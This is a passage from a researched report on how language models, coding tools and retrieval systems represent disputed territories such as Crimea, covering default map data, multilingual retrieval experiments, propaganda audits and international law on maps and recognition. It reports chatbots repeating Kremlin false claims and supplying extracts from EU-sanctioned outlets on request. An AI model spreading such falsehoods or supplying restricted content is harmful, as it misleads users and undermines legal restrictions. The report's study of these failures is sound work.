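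Correcting the map by hand is possible but fiddly. Heiss's program finds the Russian shape containing the point 45°N 34°E, in the middle of Crimea, removes it from Russia and merges it with Ukraine. The first corrected file looked right in R, but a web charting tool coloured almost the whole world as Ukraine because the merge had reversed the order of the points along the border. A model that corrected the map this way would also have to avoid this error.

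The file also does not follow the policy consistently, because it is not always updated when control changes. About seven years after the 2017 release that put Crimea in Russia, zverok noted that the data had last changed in May 2022. It still placed Mariupol, which Russia had captured that spring, in Ukraine. A map made from the data therefore showed Crimea according to control in 2014 and Mariupol according to an earlier border, which matched neither the General Assembly's view of the law nor the front line.

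### Dobrovolsky's tests of models and coding tools

Dobrovolsky needed an interactive map of Europe at work, so he asked Claude for one, then asked ChatGPT and Gemini for the same thing. All three maps showed Crimea in Russia's colours. He later gave two coding tools, Lovable and Claude Code, the prompt "make a dashboard". Both used Natural Earth data, assigned Crimea to Russia and added its population to the Russian figures.

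These results are plausible because Heiss and the Plotly maintainers describe exactly how such a map comes about, but the measurement is poorly documented. Dobrovolsky writes that he spent months examining 16 models, along with training data, variation in answers and web search. He does not report how many models drew Crimea as Russian, which versions he used, how often he repeated each request or where the dashboards' population figures came from. A tool might have taken those figures from a table, added them up using the shapes on the map or reproduced them from its training data, and each of these errors would need a different fix.

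The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks. If Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all loaded Natural Earth, their maps come from the same file. That shows models often use the file, but not that they independently hold the same assumption about Crimea.

Dobrovolsky uses download counts to indicate the scale. The four most popular map packages that work with Natural Earth's data have more than 20 million downloads a week, he writes, and more than 7,000 other packages depend on one of them, D3, and about 7,500 on another, ECharts. Downloads measure the software's reach, not how many maps show Crimea as part of Russia. D3, for example, also draws bar charts and network diagrams, and automated systems download packages every time they rebuild a website.

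### The map on Anthropic's website

Dobrovolsky's most prominent example is a map from *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Dobrovolsky's screenshot of the map shows Ukraine without Crimea. For the study, Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries, including a Ukrainian soldier and a Ukrainian entrepreneur in a war zone.

The screenshot shows that the border got past a leading AI company's own checks, but not whether a model drew the map. Anthropic used Claude to interview people, sort their answers and select quotations, but a designer could have got the same border from ordinary mapping software.

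Anthropic's website was also the subject of a dispute in November 2026, over its list of places where Claude is available. Life.ru's *Anthropic «признала» Крым и новые регионы частью РФ на сайте Claude* (2026) announced that the company had "recognised" Crimea and four other regions as Russian, because the list included Ukraine except for Crimea and the Donetsk, Kherson, Luhansk and Zaporizhzhia regions. Life.ru receives money from Russia's digital ministry. Ірта-fax's *Фейк* (2026), a Ukrainian fact-check, replied that restricting access is not recognition and that Anthropic had given legal, regulatory and security reasons for the restriction.

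The fact-check is right about the wording. An exception to "Ukraine" makes sense only if the regions would otherwise belong to Ukraine, so the entry, if anything, implies the opposite of what Life.ru reported. Russia's supporters had a better argument in the map, because it showed the peninsula outside Ukraine with no explanation.

### Stated and assumed answers

Nearly every model's answer favored Ukraine when Castillo Eslava and colleagues, and later Alali and colleagues, asked directly about Crimea. But the map Dobrovolsky requested from ChatGPT showed Crimea as Russian. Both results can be correct, because the model draws on text about law to answer a question about ownership and on a file about control to produce a map.

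The comparison is suggestive at best, since the researchers used different versions of ChatGPT at different times. Direct answers do not always favour Ukraine, either. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), GPT-4o mini's answers on Crimea leaned towards Russia when it had no retrieved documents to draw on.

Unprompted labels do not always favour Russia. Two articles in LLMpedia, an encyclopedia that language models write without looking anything up, show this. In *Crimea annexation (2014)*, GPT-5 mini gave the location as "Crimea, Ukraine" and listed Russia's de facto control as an outcome. In *Annexation of Crimea*, Llama 3.3 listed Russia and Ukraine as claimants instead of choosing between them. These are only two articles, and both are about the annexation, so their topic raises the dispute in a way that a hotel listing or a delivery form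 does not.

A fair test would ask the same model who owns Crimea and also ask it for a map or an address list, repeating each request many times in the same week. For the maps, researchers could save each program the model writes and rerun it with Natural Earth's Ukrainian file. If Crimea changed colour, the border had come from the file. If it stayed Russian, the model must have assigned Crimea to Russia in the program itself, and only then would retraining be the obvious remedy. The address lists would need no second run, since a model that writes them without looking anything up can only be drawing on its training.

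Image generators need separate tests. An image generator produces a map from patterns in its training images rather than by loading a map package, so a wrong border comes from its training. Dobrovolsky's results are for maps made with code and don't measure how often image generators draw wrong borders.

### Place names

A name can imply a territorial claim even without a map, as when a population table lists the "Republic of Crimea" rather than the "Autonomous Republic of Crimea". Publishers also follow different rules for names. National Geographic's policy, updated in June 2026, combines conventional English names with official national ones and gives priority to the naming practice of the authority in control. Natural Earth takes its translated names, which cover 26 languages and regions, from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. Version 5 of Natural Earth lets users switch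 names and borders together to match a country's view.

A model has no such switch. It has to choose a name each time, and it often uses the one in the question. Someone who asks about the weather on Takeshima will probably get a reply that calls the islands Takeshima, not Dokdo. Kim and Kim's questions about these islands concerned their ownership. To find out which name a model uses by default, researchers could give it only the islands' coordinates and ask for the weather there. They would need to do this in several languages, since "Dokdo" in a Korean reply may just be the ordinary Korean word for the place.

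## What happens when the model looks up sources

Many chatbots now use retrieval, so their answers about a disputed territory depend partly on the documents they find.

### From a question to an answer

A common form of retrieval ranks documents by how close their meaning is to that of the question. The researchers behind *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* built a system of this kind to test territorial disputes. It works in four steps:

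1. An embedding model, a program that turns text into a vector (a long list of numbers), processes every paragraph in a collection of Wikipedia articles. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The same program turns the question into a vector.
3. The system compares the question's vector with those of the paragraphs and picks the ten closest.
4. The language model receives the question and the ten paragraphs together, with an instruction to answer from them and from its prior knowledge.

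The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, cos(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|). It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Vectors in practice have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the question is (3, 4), a paragraph at (4, 3) scores 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96 and one at (5, 0) scores 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6, so the first paragraph ranks higher.

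The formula's score doesn't depend on who wrote a paragraph or whether it is true. A paragraph that calls Crimea Russian and one that calls it Ukrainian are about the same subject, so they may get almost the same score.

Commercial chatbots usually search the web, rank the results by methods their developers don't publish, and write an answer from what they find. A slant toward one side's territorial claim can enter at each stage.

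### Where a slant can enter

The first place is the pool of documents that the system can search. As with training text, free state media has an advantage here over newspapers that charge for access or block AI crawlers. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, raises this problem. Sanctions narrow the pool only partly. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found in April 2026 that Google's search results left out the websites of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, but people in the EU could still open a copy of RT's site at another address.

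In the next step, ranking, the Wikipedia system retrieved 1,885 English paragraphs with an embedding model from OpenAI and 1,102 with an open alternative called M3. Paragraphs in the language of the question were more likely to come up than those in other languages, 1.29 times as likely with OpenAI's model and 1.64 times as likely with M3. These averages cover large differences between languages. Questions in Armenian and Lao brought up only paragraphs in those languages, while questions in Nepali brought up mostly paragraphs in other languages. For questions in English, 94% of the paragraphs retrieved were in English, even when the pool included every claimant's language.

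The language of a question affects which sources a model retrieves. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te. Asked in Mandarin, DeepSeek cited Sputnik's Mandarin site for the false claim that over a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited an article on an English-language site from a network reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. A user who clicked on that citation would have seen a headline calling Lai the "Taiwan Region Leader", which implies that Taiwan is not a country.

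A model can introduce a slant when it interprets neutral documents. Six governments claim some or all of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Questions in every claimant's language retrieved the same neutral English paragraph about the islands. Asked in Vietnamese, GPT-4o chose Vietnam and explained that the documents showed Vietnam's claims to be "well-established". Asked in simplified Chinese, it chose China and cited the islands' place under a city government in Hainan. The other retrieved paragraphs may have differed between questions, so the language of the question was not necessarily the only cause.

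Requiring citations also changed some answers. GPT-4o named Vietnam as the owner of the Spratlys when asked in English or Malay, but it named China in both languages when the researchers supplied pages in the language of the question and required it to cite them. Citations help readers check a claim, but they don't make the model's choice of owner more stable.

Documents can change a model's answer even when they don't support either country's claim. For islands in the Yalu River, on the border between China and North Korea, most of the retrieved paragraphs were irrelevant and the rest were neutral. GPT-4o mini chose China without the documents, but North Korea when it answered English questions with them. GPT-4o chose China with or without them.

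### Wikipedia pages in one language or several

The same researchers put 720 questions about the 251 BorderLines territories to seven models and varied the languages of the Wikipedia pages. The table uses two of the original BorderLines measures. Consistency is the agreement between a model's answers in different languages. The bias ratio is high when a model names the listed controller more often in the controller's own language than in the languages of its rivals.

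| Model | Measure | No pages | Question's language | English and all claimants' languages | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Consistency | 82.7 | 76.9 | 85.2 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | Bias ratio (%) | 14.3 | 12.4 | 2.4 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | Consistency | 78.6 | 72.9 | 77.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Bias ratio (%) | 21.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Consistency | 70.6 | 70.9 | 74.3 | 79.2 |
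| Llama 3 8B | Bias ratio (%) | 25.4 | 24.5 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| Command-R 35B | Consistency | 66.4 | 75.2 | 83.6 | 79.8 |
| Command-R 35B | Bias ratio (%) | 31.2 | 12.9 | 6.1 | 15.8 |

All four of these models answered more consistently when given pages in several languages than when given pages only in the question's language. Single-language pages made both GPT models almost six points less consistent than they were with no pages. This would make sense if a Spanish question brings up Spanish accounts of Ceuta and an Arabic question brings up Arabic ones.

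The effect on the bias ratio is less clear. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes single-language retrieval as amplifying geopolitical bias. That is a fair description of three of the four models when the comparison is with retrieving pages in several languages. Compared with no retrieval, though, single-language pages lowered the ratio in all four. They raised it only in three other models, the smallest tested. The largest increase was in the 7-billion-parameter version of Command-R, from 3.5% to 45.8%, and adding pages in other languages brought that model's ratio down only to 40.9%.

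Three of the four models were most consistent when given only English pages, presumably because every question drew on the same collection. But speakers of every language then get English Wikipedia's view of the dispute. In every model except Llama, the bias ratio was higher with English pages than with pages in all the claimants' languages.

The clearest evidence that the pages themselves influence the answers comes from tests in which the researchers deliberately supplied pages in a different language from the question, such as Arabic pages for a Spanish question about Ceuta. In three of the four models the bias ratio fell below zero, meaning they named the listed controller less often when asked in the controller's own language than in its rivals' languages. The pages also changed answers about Crimea. Most of the opinionated pages favoured Ukraine, and GPT-4o mini, which had leaned towards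 Russia when answering from memory, consistently answered "Ukraine" when given the pages.

The pages also brought the models' English answers closer to the reference list of controllers, which the researchers describe as an improvement in factuality. But the list and the pages both come from Wikipedia, so a model that reads the pages ought to agree more with the list, whether or not Wikipedia is right about a particular island. The researchers acknowledge that the questions and the documents share a source and recommend testing other sources.

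### State media in place of Wikipedia

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* took up that suggestion and replaced the Wikipedia pages with state media articles, drawn from a collection of 58 million distinct articles. The researchers tested articles in English, which they treat as aimed at foreigners, and articles in other languages, which they treat as aimed at people at home. For each group, they searched either the outlets of the one country associated with the question's language or the pooled outlets of every claimant. With four models, this made 16 combinations.

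Agreement with the Wikipedia list fell in eight of the 16 combinations, stayed about the same in six and rose in two. When the models read Wikipedia instead, agreement rose in seven of eight combinations and stayed level in the other.

Answers diverged most when the model read English articles from only one country. The bias ratio then passed 100% for Llama and Command-R. At a ratio of 100%, for instance, a model names the listed controller 80% of the time in the controller's language but only 40% of the time in its rivals' languages. The researchers suggest that state outlets may write more polemically for foreigners than for their own public, and that models may adopt a viewpoint more readily when they read it in English. They think both contribute but did not measure them separately.

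Compared with using one country's outlets, pooling all the claimants' outlets made answers more consistent and reduced the bias ratio for every model. It also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. A model given the same mixture of claims in every language may name the same country each time, even if Wikipedia lists a different one.

Lower agreement also does not always mean the model is wrong. As with the direct questions, a model loses as many points for answering "Syria" for the Golan Heights as for answering "Morocco" for Ceuta, although most governments would accept the first answer.

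The pools also had the same imbalance between claimants as the collection. A pooled search about Crimea may return ten Russian articles, while a search about Kashmir cannot return any Indian articles. Pooling gives a claimant a chance of being read only if it has published something the crawler could collect.

The researchers used models from 2024 so that the results would be comparable with the Wikipedia experiment, and left a repeat with newer models for later. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, which may be better at recognising a partisan source. The test was also harsher than ordinary use, because the model had only state media as sources and had to name one country. It shows how much such articles can change an answer when a model has nothing else to draw on.

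### Do live chatbots repeat Russian claims?

Researchers who test live chatbots disagree about how often the chatbots repeat false claims. The best-known figures are NewsGuard's. *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) reports that NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false narratives from the Pravda network, and that the chatbots repeated the narratives in 33% of cases. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate above 28% for 11 chatbots tested in January 2026 on ten false claims from the news.

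NewsGuard also connects the problem with web search. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports NewsGuard's finding that chatbots spread false claims in response to 18% of questions in August 2024 and 35% a year later. As they gained access to the live web over that year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Part of the increase in false claims came from answering more questions. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of questions, so about 26% of their answers (18 ÷ 69) contained false claims. If the questions they declined would have produced false claims at the same rate, a little under half of the increase came from no longer declining and the rest from worse answers.

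The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) compared the sources chatbots cite in response to neutral and biased questions about the war in Ukraine. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* reports that nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state outlets, across 300 prompts in five languages. Citing an outlet doesn't necessarily mean endorsing it, since a Russian state agency is a reasonable source for what Russia's government has announced.

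The British think tank Demos asked five models about 50 claims from a sanctioned organisation that poses as a human rights group, including a story that dead Ukrainian soldiers were used in meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 52% of the answers rejected the claims in some way, 16.6% endorsed them or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, and 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was never part of the public ChatGPT.

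In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders directly asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned outlets. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that those three supplied summaries, links and word-for-word extracts. Google's Gemini and Mistral's Vibe complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) adds that some chatbots complied even after opening pages that mentioned the sanctions. The test shows that chatbots can still draw on articles from sanctioned outlets, but not how often they do so when users don't ask for those outlets by name.

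Princeton researchers Greene and Shapiro reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, published in PNAS in December 2026. They wrote a program that generates questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 responses, about three from each model per question. They then measured whether each answer repeated a Kremlin narrative, gave the Kremlin's view without correction, or cited a known propaganda outlet.

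Answers matched Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time when the questions came from the propaganda itself, and even less often for ordinary questions. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, the researchers' own account of the study, adds that when models presented the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time. The best model depended on the measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely sided with it. The models sometimes cited the Pravda network but cited reliable news sources far more often.

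### Why the figures differ

Greene and Shapiro say that earlier tests overstated the problem mainly because they "lacked scale". Small tests are imprecise. In May 2025, NewsGuard found false information in three of Claude's 45 answers, or 6.7%. If those answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 18%. It should probably be wider, because several prompts may have concerned the same story. In a test of ten claims, replacing one that every chatbot repeats with one that none repeats would lower the overall repetition rate by ten percentage points.

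The choice of questions can explain why the earlier results were all higher. Sample size alone can't, because a small sample is as likely to give a figure that is too low as one that is too high. NewsGuard picks provably false claims that are spreading at the time, while Greene and Shapiro sampled from a large body of documented propaganda. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot repeats 30% of newly invented stories and 5% of long-standing themes, such as the claim that NATO provoked the war. A test made up of new stories would correctly give 30%, while one with nine old themes for each new story would correctly give 7.5%.

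Retrieval gives a reason to expect such a gap. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a small study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found little evidence that Russian sites had manipulated chatbots by flooding the web. It suggests that chatbots cite such sites on subjects where credible information is missing, known as "data voids". Lawfare describes a Russian campaign whose false corruption stories named specific luxury properties, including a hotel and casino in Cyprus. Before a fact-checker took up that story, few reliable articles would have mentioned the casino in connection with Ukraine, so a search would mostly have found the sites that spread it. A search on an old theme would also find years of reliable coverage.

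The tests also count different things as failures. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a NewsGuard audit, found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal counts as a failure to debunk, but because it contains no propaganda, it would not count as a match with a narrative in Greene and Shapiro's study.

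It also matters what people would use instead of a chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test, carried out with NewsGuard, in which chatbots correctly debunked Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026), another edition of the same story, reports that chatbots were also less likely than search engines to spread falsehoods uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

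On balance, Greene and Shapiro's figure is the better guide to how often people encounter Kremlin narratives in answers about Ukraine, because they asked far more questions, including ordinary ones. NewsGuard's figures are more useful as a warning about new and obscure stories.

Neither test measures territorial claims. Greene and Shapiro's summary gives one overall rate for propaganda questions, with no count of those about territory. ISD's prompts were about NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes. Some other tests do cover territory. The ten claims NewsGuard used in an earlier audit of Chinese models included disputes in the South China Sea, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. The status of Crimea is one of 14 topics in a benchmark sponsored by the Estonian government, described in Ars Technica's *These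 LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026).

Counting narratives would miss most implicit claims. For example, an answer that debunks a Russian story and then places Simferopol in Russia would pass every audit described above. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) examined how models write about the war, including the place names they use, and found that models can follow one side's framing even when they look neutral on standard tests.

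### When grounding helps

Looking up sources helps most with facts that are tied to a date and backed by several independent reports, such as who governs a town this month. A dated article also lets the reader check the answer. When reliable sources broadly agree, looking them up can correct a model's memory, as it did for GPT-4o mini on Crimea.

The same mechanism would probably have moved that model's answers in the opposite direction if its ten pages had come from Russian outlets. When all the sources come from one claimant, or the search ranking returns pages in only one claimant's language, retrieval only changes whose claim the model repeats. For Kashmir or the Spratlys, a better search can at most help a model report who claims what, but both experiments required the model to choose a single owner.

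Blocking unreliable sites has limits as well. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's websites in March 2025 and began citing its posts on VK, a Russian social network. FDD wants AI companies to give state-controlled media less weight in general. That makes sense for questions about what happened, but for a question about what a government claims, its own outlets are often the best evidence. Rules about sources should therefore depend on the question. This matters especially to analysts who record conflicts.

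The operator of a retrieval system can check which situation applies by copying the deliberate mismatch from the Wikipedia experiment. This means keeping the question and its language fixed, replacing one claimant's documents with another's, and running the model again. If the country in the answer changes, the model is repeating whichever claim the search found.

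## Whether a model's answer makes a claim more legitimate

A territorial claim can be legitimate because the law supports it or because people regard it as rightful. A chatbot's answer has almost no bearing on the law, since courts decide who owns a territory from treaties, official acts and the conduct of governments. The answer may have more effect on opinion. Experiments have shown that chatbots can change people's political views, but no known experiment has tested whether they change beliefs about who owns a territory.

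### How a state acquires title

Title is the legal basis of a state's right to a territory. It often comes from a treaty, or from the borders a former colony had when it became independent. Without either, a state can rely on its continued display of authority, but it must show that it intended to act as sovereign and that it actually governed.

The International Court of Justice's *Frontier Dispute Case (Burkina Faso / Mali)*, decided in 1986, explains how title relates to control. Both countries had been part of French West Africa, so the judges had to find out where the colonial administration had drawn the line between them. They distinguished four situations:

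| Situation | Legal effect of governing the territory |
|---|---|
| The state that governs also holds title | Confirms that it is exercising its right |
| One state governs but another holds title | The holder of the title prevails |
| Nobody holds title | The court must take it into account |
| A title exists but its extent is unclear | Can show how the title was interpreted in practice |

If the General Assembly is right about Crimea, the peninsula belongs in the second row, and Russia's administration of it since 2014 does not give Russia title. Russia would put it in the first row. Both sides agree that Russia governs Crimea but disagree about who has title.

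### What a map can prove

Burkina Faso and Mali gave the judges a large collection of maps. The judges held that maps "merely constitute information which varies in accuracy from case to case" and cannot create title by themselves. They made an exception for a map that physically expresses the will of the states concerned, such as one annexed to an official text. Any other map must be weighed with the other evidence and cannot shift the burden of proof.

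The judges also warned against trusting a map's borders just because the rest of the map is accurate. Aerial and satellite photography had made maps much better at showing rivers and hills, they wrote, but had not made place names and frontiers more reliable, because people add those. The same caution applies when a chatbot gets Simferopol's population and climate right and then assigns the city to a country.

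The judges did rely on one map, which France's national mapping institute made from surveys between 1958 and 1960, before the two countries became independent. Where the colonial texts were too vague to follow, the cartographers recorded the frontier from what district heads, village chiefs and local people told them. The judges treated the map as decisive wherever other evidence was missing or did not show an exact line, because its makers were neutral and had surveyed the area at the right time. According to the Court's summary, *Case Concerning the Frontier Dispute* (1986), parts of the final frontier follow the map's line of small crosses.

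A model's answer would be much weaker evidence. The French cartographers had visited the area and could explain how they had placed the line. A model combines text by people who may never have been there, and usually nobody can trace a sentence back to a survey or a witness. If the answer cites a useful document, the court can read that instead.

Even an official-looking document can fail to create legal title to territory. In a dispute between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, the International Court of Justice decided by 14 votes to one that the Bata Convention was not a treaty with the force of law and therefore not a legal title. According to Fietta's *The ICJ rules on land and maritime dispute*, the judges considered the document's terms, the circumstances in which it was drawn up and how the two states later behaved.

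### The map that decided who owned a temple

The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962) shows how a map can gain legal force it did not originally have. The temple stands on a mountain range between Cambodia and Thailand. A 1904 treaty between Siam (now Thailand) and France, which then ran Cambodia's foreign relations, set the border along the watershed, the line that separates the areas drained by different rivers. A joint commission was to work out exactly where that line ran.

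Siam lacked the technical means to make the maps, so it asked French officers to make them. Their map, finished in 1907, put the temple in Cambodia. The commission had stopped work by then and never approved the map, so the Court found that it was not binding when it was made.

The map's status changed because of what Siam did afterwards. The French sent the maps to the Siamese government in 1908, and its interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked them. In 1930 the prince visited the temple, where a French official formally received him, and Siam did not object. A survey in 1934–35 found that the line on the map differed from the watershed, but Thailand went on publishing maps that showed the temple in Cambodia. Thailand first questioned the map in talks with Cambodia in 1958.

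The Court concluded that Thailand had accepted the line. Thailand had also benefited from the 1904 treaty for fifty years, while France and Cambodia had relied on its acceptance of the map, so Thailand could no longer deny that acceptance. Thailand argued that it had possessed the temple all along, but the judges gave little weight to the acts of local officials because the central government had behaved as if the map were correct. They found, by nine votes to three, that the temple was in Cambodian territory.

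The case is a weak analogy for AI. Its faulty map prevailed over the text of a treaty because one of the two states had accepted the map for several decades, against its own interest. The equivalent for Crimea would be for Ukraine's government to publish maps showing the peninsula as Russian for many years, without protest from anyone in Kyiv. Ukraine has done the opposite, and a chatbot's map does not amount to acceptance by Ukraine.

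### The duty not to recognise

International law also limits how other states may respond when one state seizes territory. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the rule in Article 41 of its articles on state responsibility, which appears with a commentary in the United Nations' *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation under this chapter*. Article 41 forbids states to recognise as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, a rule that no state may set aside, such as the ban on aggression. The duty covers implied as well as formal recognition, and it also binds the state that committed the breach.

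The commentary traces the principle to 1932, when the United States refused to accept the results of Japan's seizure of Manchuria. When Iraq declared a "comprehensive and eternal merger" with Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council decided that the annexation had no legal validity, and no state recognised it. The Council also told states and international organisations to avoid any dealing that others might interpret as recognition, much as the General Assembly later did for Crimea.

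In July 2024 the International Court of Justice (2024) found Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory unlawful and applied the same duty, holding that no state may recognise the resulting situation as legal. Becker, in *Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices of Israel*, reports that the Court extended the duty to international organisations by 12 votes to three. The opinion was advisory, so it is not binding in the way a judgment between two states is.

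The duty has limits that affect how people should read a model's output. While South Africa was unlawfully governing Namibia, the Court said other states could still accept South Africa's registrations of births, deaths and marriages there, because ignoring them would only harm the inhabitants. Using a record made by the authority in control therefore does not always endorse that authority. For example, a database can include a birth certificate issued by Russian authorities in Simferopol without treating the city as part of Russia.

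The other limit is that calling Crimea "disputed" does not amount to recognising Russia's claim to it, even when a tribunal uses the word. In 2020, in a case Ukraine had brought against Russia over its rights in the waters around Crimea, the arbitrators had to decide whether they could acknowledge a dispute over the peninsula's status. Ukraine relied on the General Assembly's resolutions, but the arbitrators concluded that these did not prohibit them from recognising that a dispute existed. A chatbot that calls Crimea disputed may still annoy Ukrainians, and some would say that it grants Russia too much.

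### When a state adopts a model's answer

Only states and international organisations have the standing to recognise a territorial change, so a private company's output is not recognition. The law can, however, treat some private conduct as a state's, under rules set out in the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The general rule is that "the conduct of private persons is not as such attributable to the State", according to the International Law Commission's commentary, as quoted on IHRDA, a site that collects African human rights rulings.

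There are three main ways for a model's output to become a state's act:

- A government body publishes it. Under article 4, whatever a state organ does counts as the state's conduct, and under article 7 this holds even if the official had no permission.
- A state instructs a company to produce it, or directs or controls the company as it does so (article 8).
- A state "acknowledges and adopts" the company's conduct as its own (article 11).

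The first is the most likely in practice. Suppose a foreign ministry in a third country asks a coding assistant for a map of Europe. The assistant writes a program that draws the map from Natural Earth's default file, which puts Crimea in Russia's colour, and the ministry posts the map on its website. It makes no difference in law that a model wrote the program. The map is now the ministry's own publication, and Ukraine could reasonably protest.

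But a published map is not automatically an act of recognition. Other governments would look at whether the ministry corrected the map, whether the map carried a disclaimer, and how the country had voted at the UN. If the country had supported Ukraine throughout and replaced the map the next day, nobody could seriously argue that it had changed its policy. If it kept the map, printed it in school atlases and opened a consulate in Simferopol under a Russian permit, the map would be some evidence of a change in policy. Even recognition by a third country would not transfer title, since that country has no right to give Crimea away.

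Article 8 has limited importance here. If China ordered a company to make its model describe Taiwan as a Chinese province, the output might count as China's conduct, but China's position is already well known. A general law binding every map company is also different from an instruction to produce a particular map.

Similarly, Article 9 of the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of International Organizations* treats private conduct as an organisation's own if, and to the extent that, the organisation acknowledges and adopts it. A UN agency that copied a model's country labels into an official dataset would be responsible for them, and might breach its own duty of non-recognition. UN maps carry disclaimers partly so that readers don't take their labels as recognition of a territorial claim. An agency that uses a model's labels needs to make sure its disclaimer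 covers them too.

### A border error on Google Maps

The best-known case of a government official citing a technology company's border began in October 2010, on an island in the San Juan River between Nicaragua and Costa Rica. Edén Pastora, a former guerrilla leader, was in charge of Nicaragua's dredging of the river. According to Ogle Earth's *About Costa Rica, Nicaragua, their mutual border, and Google* (2010), Pastora was already arguing on 22 October that the area was a no man's land, because the river had changed course since a nineteenth-century award fixed the border. By 2 November he had discovered that Google Maps showed the top of the island as Nicaraguan, and he used this to justify a troop camp there.

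Pastora told the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación, "See the satellite photo on Google and there you see the border" (translation quoted in Weintraub's *Not an Onion headline*, 2010). Weintraub's article opened by saying that an error on Google Maps had caused an international conflict. The Tico Times' *Nicaragua’s Pastora Calls Google Map Scandal ‘Foolishness’* (2010) complained that the foreign press had covered the story with more enthusiasm than accuracy. Ogle Earth's dates support that complaint, because Pastora made his claim at least eleven days before he is known to have mentioned the map.

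Google's *Regarding the boundary between Costa Rica and Nicaragua* (2010) admitted that its line was wrong by up to 2.7 kilometres and traced the error to data from the US State Department, which supplied a correction. Luo's *Costa Rican-Nicaraguan Country Border Updated on Google Earth* (2010) reported a week later that Google had fixed the border on Google Earth and was still working on Google Maps. The State Department had supplied a border that favoured Nicaragua, Google had published it, and a Nicaraguan official had cited it, yet nobody treated the United States as having recognised Nicaragua's claim.

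In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, decided in December 2015, the International Court of Justice relied on an 1858 treaty and the awards that interpreted it, and gave maps only limited significance. Satellite images did not prove Nicaragua's argument that a channel had existed before the dredging. The Court found that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's territorial sovereignty (press release, *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*, 2015).

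Google's mistake had no effect on legal title to the territory, but it let an official cite a seemingly neutral source to reporters. Officials could use a chatbot's answer the same way. They could also ask several chatbots, in several languages, and quote the one that agreed with them.

Google has since become better known for showing different borders to different viewers. In 2020 the Washington Post reported that people in India saw Kashmir inside a solid Indian border, while people elsewhere saw a dotted line marking a dispute. These lines are better understood as Google complying with different laws than as acts of recognition, which would mean that Google was accepting and questioning India's claim at the same time. The practice could still matter a great deal for public opinion, since each audience sees a border that confirms what its own government says, with no sign that other people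 see a different one.

### The argument about opinion

The claim that chatbots make territorial claims look more rightful depends on a chain of premises:

1. People see models' answers about disputed territories.
2. They regard the answers as impartial.
3. The answers change what they believe.
4. The changed beliefs affect the dispute.

Castillo Eslava and colleagues emphasise the second premise most, but the argument can hold without it. A reader might consider a chatbot biased and still remember the country it named. Impartiality is essential only to the stronger conclusion that a chatbot legitimises a territorial claim more than an encyclopedia or newspaper would with the same words.

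*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* cites the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, in which 10% of respondents had used chatbots for news in the previous week. That figure is a poor estimate of how many people see territorial claims from models. Most news questions have nothing to do with disputed borders, so the share who ask about one in a given week must be far smaller. But the survey question also leaves out people who ask for a hotel or a map, or who visit a website whose map a model helped to make, and nobody seems to have counted them.

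The second premise has less support. Ülgen (2025), in *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, writes that students of international relations who use models "will inevitably be conditioned by the answers they receive". The study put ten prompts about world politics to five models and found clear differences between the models, for example over NATO, but it did not test any students.

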